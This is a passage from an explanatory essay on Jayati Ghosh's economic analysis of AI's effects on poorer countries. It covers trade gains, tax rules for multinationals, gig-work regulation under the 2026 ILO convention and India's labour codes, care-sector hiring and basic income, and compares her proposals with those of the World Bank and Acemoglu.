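AI could also open trade to new countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. An earlier translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. AI translation might help countries whose graduates speak little English, but India and the Philippines would lose some of the advantage their English speakers give them.

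Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, is hopeful for a different reason. In an interview reported by Business Today (2026), he accepted that AI was a challenge for software exporters but thought India's services could keep growing in many other areas. That may preserve India's export income, but it would not give jobs to everyone leaving the farms unless those other services employed far more people than software has.

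### Who keeps the savings?

Most of the gains from even a successful export industry may go abroad. Chandrasekhar and Ghosh cited an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute that the United States kept 78% of the value created by American offshoring in 2002. Countries such as India received the other 22%, or 33 cents for each dollar that American companies spent. Of those 33 cents, 10 went to workers, 10 to local profits, 9 to suppliers and 4 to governments.

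The 78% figure depends on McKinsey's assumption that Americans who lost their jobs would find other productive work. Without that assumption, the American share is about two-thirds, which is still an unequal division.

Ghosh blames much of this inequality on international rules. In the 2017 interview, she argued that trade and investment agreements strengthen patent protection and let foreign investors bring claims against governments whose regulations or taxes reduce their profits. Tax evasion then deprives governments of more money. These trade and investment rules help companies collect rent, which is income from controlling something scarce, such as a patent or a dominant platform, rather than from producing more.

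Ghosh calls this system a 21st-century form of imperialism. Earlier empires ruled colonies, and after the Second World War the United States relied on its political and economic dominance. Today, in her account, laws and treaties give capital power over labour, so an Indian software billionaire can gain from the system while an American call-centre worker loses. She links the system to a falling wage share in both rich and poor countries.

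Ghosh did not apply this to AI, but one easily could. A few companies own the leading models, and businesses everywhere pay to use them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* cites Stanford figures that put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, about five-sixths of the world total.

In a 2021 theoretical paper, Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar concern through a different argument. The paper is independent of Ghosh's work, though Joseph Stiglitz later co-wrote the 2026 *Guardian* article on growth with her. Because the paper is theoretical, it describes what AI could do and does not measure what it has done.

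They judge whether a technology lowers wages by whether firms want more or fewer workers at the old wage. If firms want fewer, wages can fall even though society can produce more. For a country that mainly exports labour-intensive products, the terms of trade also worsen. The price of its exports falls relative to the price of its imports, so it has to sell more hours of work to buy the same machine or medicine.

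Exporters of raw materials face the same danger if AI helps factories to use less of them. Korinek and Stiglitz illustrate this with a simple model in which rich countries combine skilled labour, L, with imported natural resources, N, to produce world output, Y:

Y = L^γ × N^(1−γ)

In a competitive market, skilled workers receive a share γ of output and resource exporters receive the remaining 1 − γ. If a new technology reduced the exporters' share from 30% to 20%, world output would have to grow by half for them to earn as much as before.

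Information technology tends to produce winner-takes-all markets, because a company that has built a good system can serve the whole world from one place. Korinek and Stiglitz expect a small number of "superstar" firms in a few powerful countries to benefit. A government could tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but no government can do this for the whole world, so an entire country may end up worse off.

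The earlier example of a firm that automates and keeps 60 of its 100 workers shows how this could happen. Its annual profit rose by 40, so a government that taxed away the whole increase could employ all 40 redundant workers at their old wage of 1. If the firm pays 10 a year to a foreign AI company, only 30 remains to tax, and at least ten people stay out of work.

The country has also become poorer, at least at first, because its workers have lost 40 in wages and its firm has gained only 30. To make up the difference, the 40 people who lost their jobs would have to produce something worth at least 10 in total, or a quarter of their old wage each. But if they open stalls and take customers from existing vendors, they add very little to the country's output.

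Foreign clients can also take part of the gain. If the firm is an outsourcing company, its clients know that AI has reduced its costs and will ask for a discount. A discount of 20 would leave only 10 to tax. Chandrasekhar and Ghosh similarly warned in 2006 that competition among poor countries would push prices down and pass the benefit of low wages to international corporations. The industry's hopes depend on the same lower prices persuading clients to buy more.

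The size of the AI fee depends on competition. A monopolist could charge almost 40, because the firm would still save a little by automating. If many companies sold similar systems, the fee would fall towards the cost of running them, and most of the gain would stay with the user or its clients. Mishra and colleagues, who are much more optimistic than Ghosh, also warn that a monopoly could keep the savings as profit, in which case prices would not fall and the extra demand would not appear.

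### What would happen if AI shares crashed?

In a November 2025 column carried by the Nepali Times, Ghosh warned of a more immediate danger, a financial bubble. She saw the flood of money into hyped AI shares as one of several signs of it, along with cryptocurrencies and heavy borrowing by lightly regulated lenders. She said another major financial crisis would come, but gave no date.

A crash in America would reach poor countries through trade and finance. Americans would buy fewer imports and take fewer foreign holidays, and migrants who lost their jobs would send less money home. Investors would move their money into dollars, so poorer countries' currencies would fall. If a currency loses 20% of its value against the dollar, a dollar debt costs 25% more to repay in local money. Governments afraid of losing more capital would hesitate to increase spending to fight the recession. Ghosh expected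 the worst damage in indebted countries that had relied on exports to rich ones, since Trump's tariffs had already weakened these exporters.

The Indian government's Economic Survey of January 2026 gave a 10–20% chance to a worst case in which AI sets off a global shock worse than the 2008 financial crisis.

Ghosh's description of the shares as hype is more open to question. AI has become much more capable since November 2025, and businesses pay for it because it does useful work, as many of the Indian firms in the ICRIER survey report. Later advances and revenues may justify much of the investment. But investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds. Internet shares crashed in 2000, even though the internet became as important as people had hoped in 1999. A similar crash in AI shares would hurt a country with large dollar debts, even if AI eventually earned back everything invested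 in it.

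## What policies does Ghosh propose, and would they be enough?

Ghosh wants governments to hire many more care workers, make platforms responsible for their workers, and tax multinationals and the very rich more heavily. She supports a basic income only if public services and job programmes stay in place. These policies would help, but probably would not be enough. The corporate tax reform she supports would pay for only part of a large care programme, and her proposals do not address which AI poor countries should use or who should control it. She made these proposals in response to automation, platform work, poverty and tax avoidance, so applying them to AI is an inference.

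### Hiring people to do care work

Ghosh gave no figures for the public hiring she called for in 2016, but a simple formula shows how many people a government could employ:

care jobs as a share of all workers = (care wage bill ÷ GDP) ÷ (care wage ÷ output per worker)

Suppose a government spends 1% of GDP on care, four-fifths of the money goes on wages, and a care worker earns half of what the average worker produces. The government can then hire 1.6% of the workforce. In India, which has roughly 600 million workers, that would be almost 10 million jobs, compared with about 6 million in the whole information technology industry. The spending and pay figures are invented, and doubling care workers' pay would cut the number of jobs the same budget creates to just under 5 million.

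The extra jobs created when care workers spend their wages are less certain. When these workers buy more food, their spending creates work for others only if farmers can grow more. Otherwise, as Kalecki warned, it mostly pushes up prices. A care programme may therefore also need investment in farming.

The most serious objection is that indebted governments cannot afford to hire millions of people. Ghosh partly accepted this in 2017, when she said that the UN's development goals would require massive increases in public spending and that tax systems, tax evasion and austerity limited what governments could do. Her answer is to change the tax rules and abandon austerity. That is a good answer for a government that undertaxes its rich, but a weaker one for a government with large dollar debts, because nurseries do not bring in the dollars needed to repay them. Nurseries let mothers take paid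 work, but if that work is informal, the government recovers little of its spending through taxes.

Automation could also reach care work. In *Care Work as the Work of the Future*, Chandrasekhar and Ghosh (2016) expected face-to-face contact to give care workers some protection. But ORF Middle East, a think tank, cites estimates that machines could do up to 40% of household labour within a decade. This would save a lot of time for women who do this work unpaid, but could put paid cleaners and cooks out of work. The argument for public jobs is therefore stronger for nurses and nursery teachers than for some of the other workers Ghosh includes in care.

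### Making platforms responsible for their workers

In 2016, Ghosh wrote that people must fight the idea that platforms are not employers. She also expected platforms' technology to make labour law easier to enforce, and inspectors could indeed use the records that apps keep.

Ten years later, her position has gained considerable international support. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Conference adopted the first binding global standards for platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. The United States voted against them, and India's government abstained.

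The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments to decide who is an employee based mainly on the facts of the work, so a platform could not avoid its obligations just by calling a driver self-employed in the contract. Platforms would have to tell workers how automated systems affect them, explain important decisions in writing and review account closures, with "appropriate human involvement".

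The rules on pay are weaker. Platforms must pay all workers in full and on time, but only employees have a right to the minimum wage and to compensation for expenses. Governments need only consider extending the minimum wage to self-employed workers. A platform that offered a self-employed rider ten rupees for a delivery would comply if it paid the full amount on time.

Another gap is that the new ILO convention does not directly address waiting time. Subasinghe, the legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, notes that platforms often pay only for time spent on a job, and that unpaid time can make up 40% of working time. At that share, a driver who earns 100 rupees an hour while carrying passengers would earn 60 for each hour logged on. Subasinghe argues that older ILO conventions already cover waiting time.

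An Indian gig workers' union called the Convention a "compromised text" that left too much discretion to governments, according to Counterview's *'Warning, not a victory'* (2026). The text supports this complaint because it lets governments exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where they see substantial problems. The Convention also binds only countries that ratify it and cannot take effect before June 2027. The ILO cannot enforce it, although a complaint can lead to an investigation.

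The Convention leaves out much of the piece-rate work that worried Ghosh. It applies only to platforms that use automated decision-making, so it doesn't cover a woman who stitches garments at home for a local contractor. It also doesn't protect workers whom AI replaces, because its rules on AI cover only how platforms manage their workers.

Ghosh has good reason to want international rules. In 2017 she warned that the threat of companies moving elsewhere creates a race to the bottom. This threat is weak for taxi rides, because a platform cannot serve passengers in Mumbai with drivers in Manila. It is much stronger for translation and coding, because clients could hire people in another country if India alone raised pay for online freelancers.

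### What India's new labour law provides

India has chosen to give gig workers some social security without making them employees. The Code on Social Security defines gig work as work outside a traditional employment relationship, which is almost the opposite of what Ghosh wanted. PIB, the government's press office, says platforms must contribute 1–2% of their annual turnover to a welfare fund, capped at 5% of what they pay workers.

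Suppose a passenger pays 100 rupees for a ride, and the driver gets 80 and the platform keeps 20. The platform owes one or two rupees if turnover means the whole fare, but less than half a rupee if it means only the platform's share. Telangana Today's *ILO’s proposal to create binding global standards for gig and platform workers* cites estimates that employee status would raise platforms' costs by 20–30%. On the driver's 80 rupees alone, that would be 16 to 24 rupees. The welfare levy is therefore far cheaper for platforms than employee status, but it also gives workers much less.

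The main argument against Ghosh's proposal is the cost of giving drivers employee status. If fares rise, passengers take fewer rides and some drivers lose work, which is a serious problem in a country with so few regular jobs. But fares are low partly because drivers pay for their own accidents, illnesses and old age. Better rules would make some of these costs visible, and platforms could cover part of them by taking lower commissions.

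The levy can still raise useful amounts. Reddy (2026) reports in *Telangana Gig Workers Welfare Fund May Mobilise up to Rs 206 Cr* that a 2% levy in the state of Telangana could bring in up to 2.06 billion rupees a year. If half a million workers shared it equally, each would get about 4,100 rupees a year, or roughly 340 a month. That could help pay for insurance but not replace a lost income.

India finalised its national rules in May 2026 and in October announced the board that will oversee schemes for gig workers. To qualify for benefits, workers need 90 days with one platform or 120 days across several in the previous financial year, according to the legal news site LatestLaws. An office worker who loses a job to AI and starts making deliveries may therefore have to wait months for protection.

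Kaushiki Sanyal of the JustJobs Network, writing in Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India’s labour laws*, notes that India has no national minimum for gig workers' earnings. Jharkhand is an exception among the states, because its law provides for minimum pay based on a task's time and distance. Sanyal also warns that welfare boards for construction workers have left large sums unspent in some states. Still, Sanyal sees no compelling reason for India to ratify the ILO Convention immediately, because the central government and the states are still trying out different rules.

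### Basic income as an addition

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Ghosh discussed it in 2017 as a response to poverty in India, not to AI. She would support it only if the government kept and expanded its food, health, education and rural employment programmes. She feared that politicians would use cash to replace these services, and that the payments would be too small to buy the same things privately. She cited the pension for people below the poverty line, only 200 rupees a month, as evidence of how little the state was willing to pay.

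AI makes the case for cash payments somewhat stronger. A government can pay people quickly without building nurseries or training nurses, and cash also reaches informal workers whose earnings fall when former clerks compete with them. A small income also lets people refuse the worst piece rates, which a welfare fund for accidents does not.

The drawback is that paying everyone 5% of average income costs 5% of GDP, before administration. The payment would help a destitute family a great deal but replace very little of a bookkeeper's lost salary. In the earlier care example, the same budget could employ 8% of the workforce. The job programme gives much more to far fewer people, so the better choice depends on whether AI puts a few people out of work or pushes down earnings across the informal economy.

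Ghosh's condition seems right for countries where public services are poor. A cash payment cannot buy treatment in a village that has no clinic, and private clinics may not open there if patients have only a few hundred rupees to spend. She does not demand that a government fix its services before it pays any cash. Such a rule could delay help indefinitely, whereas a modest payment could begin while services improve.

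Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, prefers wider share ownership. In a November 2026 video from the Chinese business daily Yicai, he warned that AI could cause mass unemployment and let a few people control society. Shares would give people part of the profits, but most of the leading AI companies are based outside countries like Kenya or Bangladesh. Distributing shares in local companies there would not give people any of the foreign companies' profits.

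### Taxing multinationals and extreme wealth

Ghosh co-chairs the Independent Commission for the Reform of International Corporate Taxation, which wants multinationals to pay more tax where they do business. Joseph Stiglitz is also a member. Their February 2026 article in Social Europe, *Will Democracy Govern Capitalism — or Be Consumed by It?*, attacks an agreement that exempted American multinationals from much of the 15% global minimum tax. More than 145 countries accepted the exemption in January, after pressure from the Trump administration.

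The minimum tax was supposed to make tax havens less useful. Suppose an American company earns 100 in a country that taxes profits at 30%, and another 100 in a haven that does not tax them. Its average rate is 15%. Under the American rules, it would owe extra tax only if its worldwide average were below 14%, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, so it owes nothing more. The original agreement applied the minimum to each country separately, so the company would have owed 15 on its profit in the haven.

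The exemption covers only parts of the tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Firms Likely to See Relief From Global Minimum Tax Dilemma* (2026). A country can still charge its own 15% minimum on profits that American companies report there, but this helps less if a company has already moved its profits elsewhere.

Stiglitz and Ghosh therefore want "unitary taxation". Current rules treat a multinational's branches as separate companies, so a branch in India can pay high fees to one in a tax haven and report almost no profit. A unitary system would add up the group's worldwide profit and divide it among countries according to things harder to move, such as sales and employees.

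Stiglitz and Ghosh mention technology companies and digital services but do not apply the proposal to AI. It would be useful there, but how much profit each country can tax depends on the formula. Suppose an AI company makes 5% of its sales in India and has 1% of its employees there. India can tax 3% of the company's profit if sales and employees count equally, and 5% if only sales count. A country that buys a lot of AI but has few AI engineers would do better if sales counted for more. If the company makes a loss, a tax on profits raises nothing, so a tax on payments for digital services might work better.

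Governments have already found such taxes hard to keep. In *A tax victory for multinationals over people*, Stiglitz, Ocampo and Ghosh (2025) complained that India and Canada had given in on digital taxes. The United Nations is negotiating a convention that could include taxes on cross-border digital services, and negotiators aim to finish it in 2027. The United States has left the talks, which makes agreement easier but retaliation more likely.

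Stiglitz and Ghosh say the present system costs governments at least $240 billion a year. That is about 0.2% of world output, so even recovering all of it would not fund care programmes costing 1% of GDP everywhere. They also look to wealth taxes for money. They praise a Tunisian levy of 0.5–1% on the assets of residents with more than $1 million, and a French proposal to tax the largest fortunes at 2%, though France's National Assembly at first rejected it. Such taxes could raise much more in countries with many rich people than in countries with few.

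They also argue that growth in Brazil, Spain and Colombia is powerful evidence for progressive taxation. The evidence is weak because they chose three countries that grew and did not compare them with similar countries that did not change their taxes. Taxing the rich may still be a good way to pay for nurses, even if it doesn't increase growth.

### Should poor countries change how they use AI?

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* pays more attention to the technology. It recommends that poor countries first adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local languages and needs. Building the most advanced models is too expensive for most of these countries. The Bank is particularly hopeful about "small AI", cheap tools that work by text message or voice call, such as a service that gives farmers weather forecasts on a basic phone.

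AI that helps a village nurse recognise a disease fits Ghosh's care proposal, because it lets the nurse treat patients who would otherwise need to see a distant doctor. But a finance ministry could use the same tool to hire fewer nurses. For AI to improve care without reducing the number of jobs, governments would need to accept Ghosh's view that output per worker is the wrong way to judge care services.

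Ghosh and the Bank differ more clearly on regulation. The Bank recommends starting with voluntary industry standards and using existing laws where markets fail to protect people. Ghosh wants binding obligations on platforms. The history of gig work supports her, because many companies had more than a decade to offer drivers decent terms voluntarily and did not. However, a health ministry buying a diagnostic tool may learn more from an industry safety standard than from a new law that the government lacks the staff to enforce.

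Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argued in *Not All Is Well with AI* (2026), a World Bank presentation, that AI developers concentrate too much on replacing workers. He would prefer them to build tools that help people do new or harder tasks, such as an assistant that helps an electrician find a fault.

Tax policy is one reason companies choose automation. Suppose a worker costs 100 and a machine that does the same job costs 110. A 20% payroll tax raises the cost of the worker to 120, so the firm buys the machine, even though the worker would be cheaper without the tax. Acemoglu says rich countries subsidise capital in this way. The argument is weaker for poor countries, where most workers are informal and nobody pays payroll tax on their wages.

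Acemoglu and Ghosh both think markets alone will not share the gains. Acemoglu points to the Industrial Revolution, when British wages stagnated or fell for decades and improved only after political reform, labour organisation and a change in the direction of technology. But they would intervene at different stages. In the earlier example of a firm that needs only 60 of its 100 workers, Ghosh would tax the savings and hire the other 40 elsewhere. Acemoglu would rather give the firm a reason to buy AI that helps all 100 produce something better.

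Acemoglu's approach would avoid a good deal of unemployment and retraining, but it is harder for a poor country to carry out because most of the companies that decide what AI can do are abroad. Acemoglu also bases part of the argument on AI lacking human creativity, which is less convincing now that AI does original research. If one system can do nearly every task in an office job, a government cannot easily limit it to assisting workers. Ghosh's policy would still work in that case, provided the government could tax enough of the gain.

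A large country's government could combine the two by buying AI that helps teachers and nurses, as the World Bank recommends, and using taxes to hire more of both. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) reports that Acemoglu also wants to create corporate demand for such tools and show that they work. Public hospitals and schools would be sensible places to start because they can judge a tool by whether patients and pupils do better.

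Ghosh's proposals don't cover computing power, local data or how to avoid depending on one AI supplier. The World Bank recommends affordable computing, shared data and public systems that work with several providers. If a hospital system can switch suppliers, its current supplier has less power to raise fees. A government does not need its own giant data centre for this, and most poor countries would employ far more people if they spent the data centre's budget on nurses.
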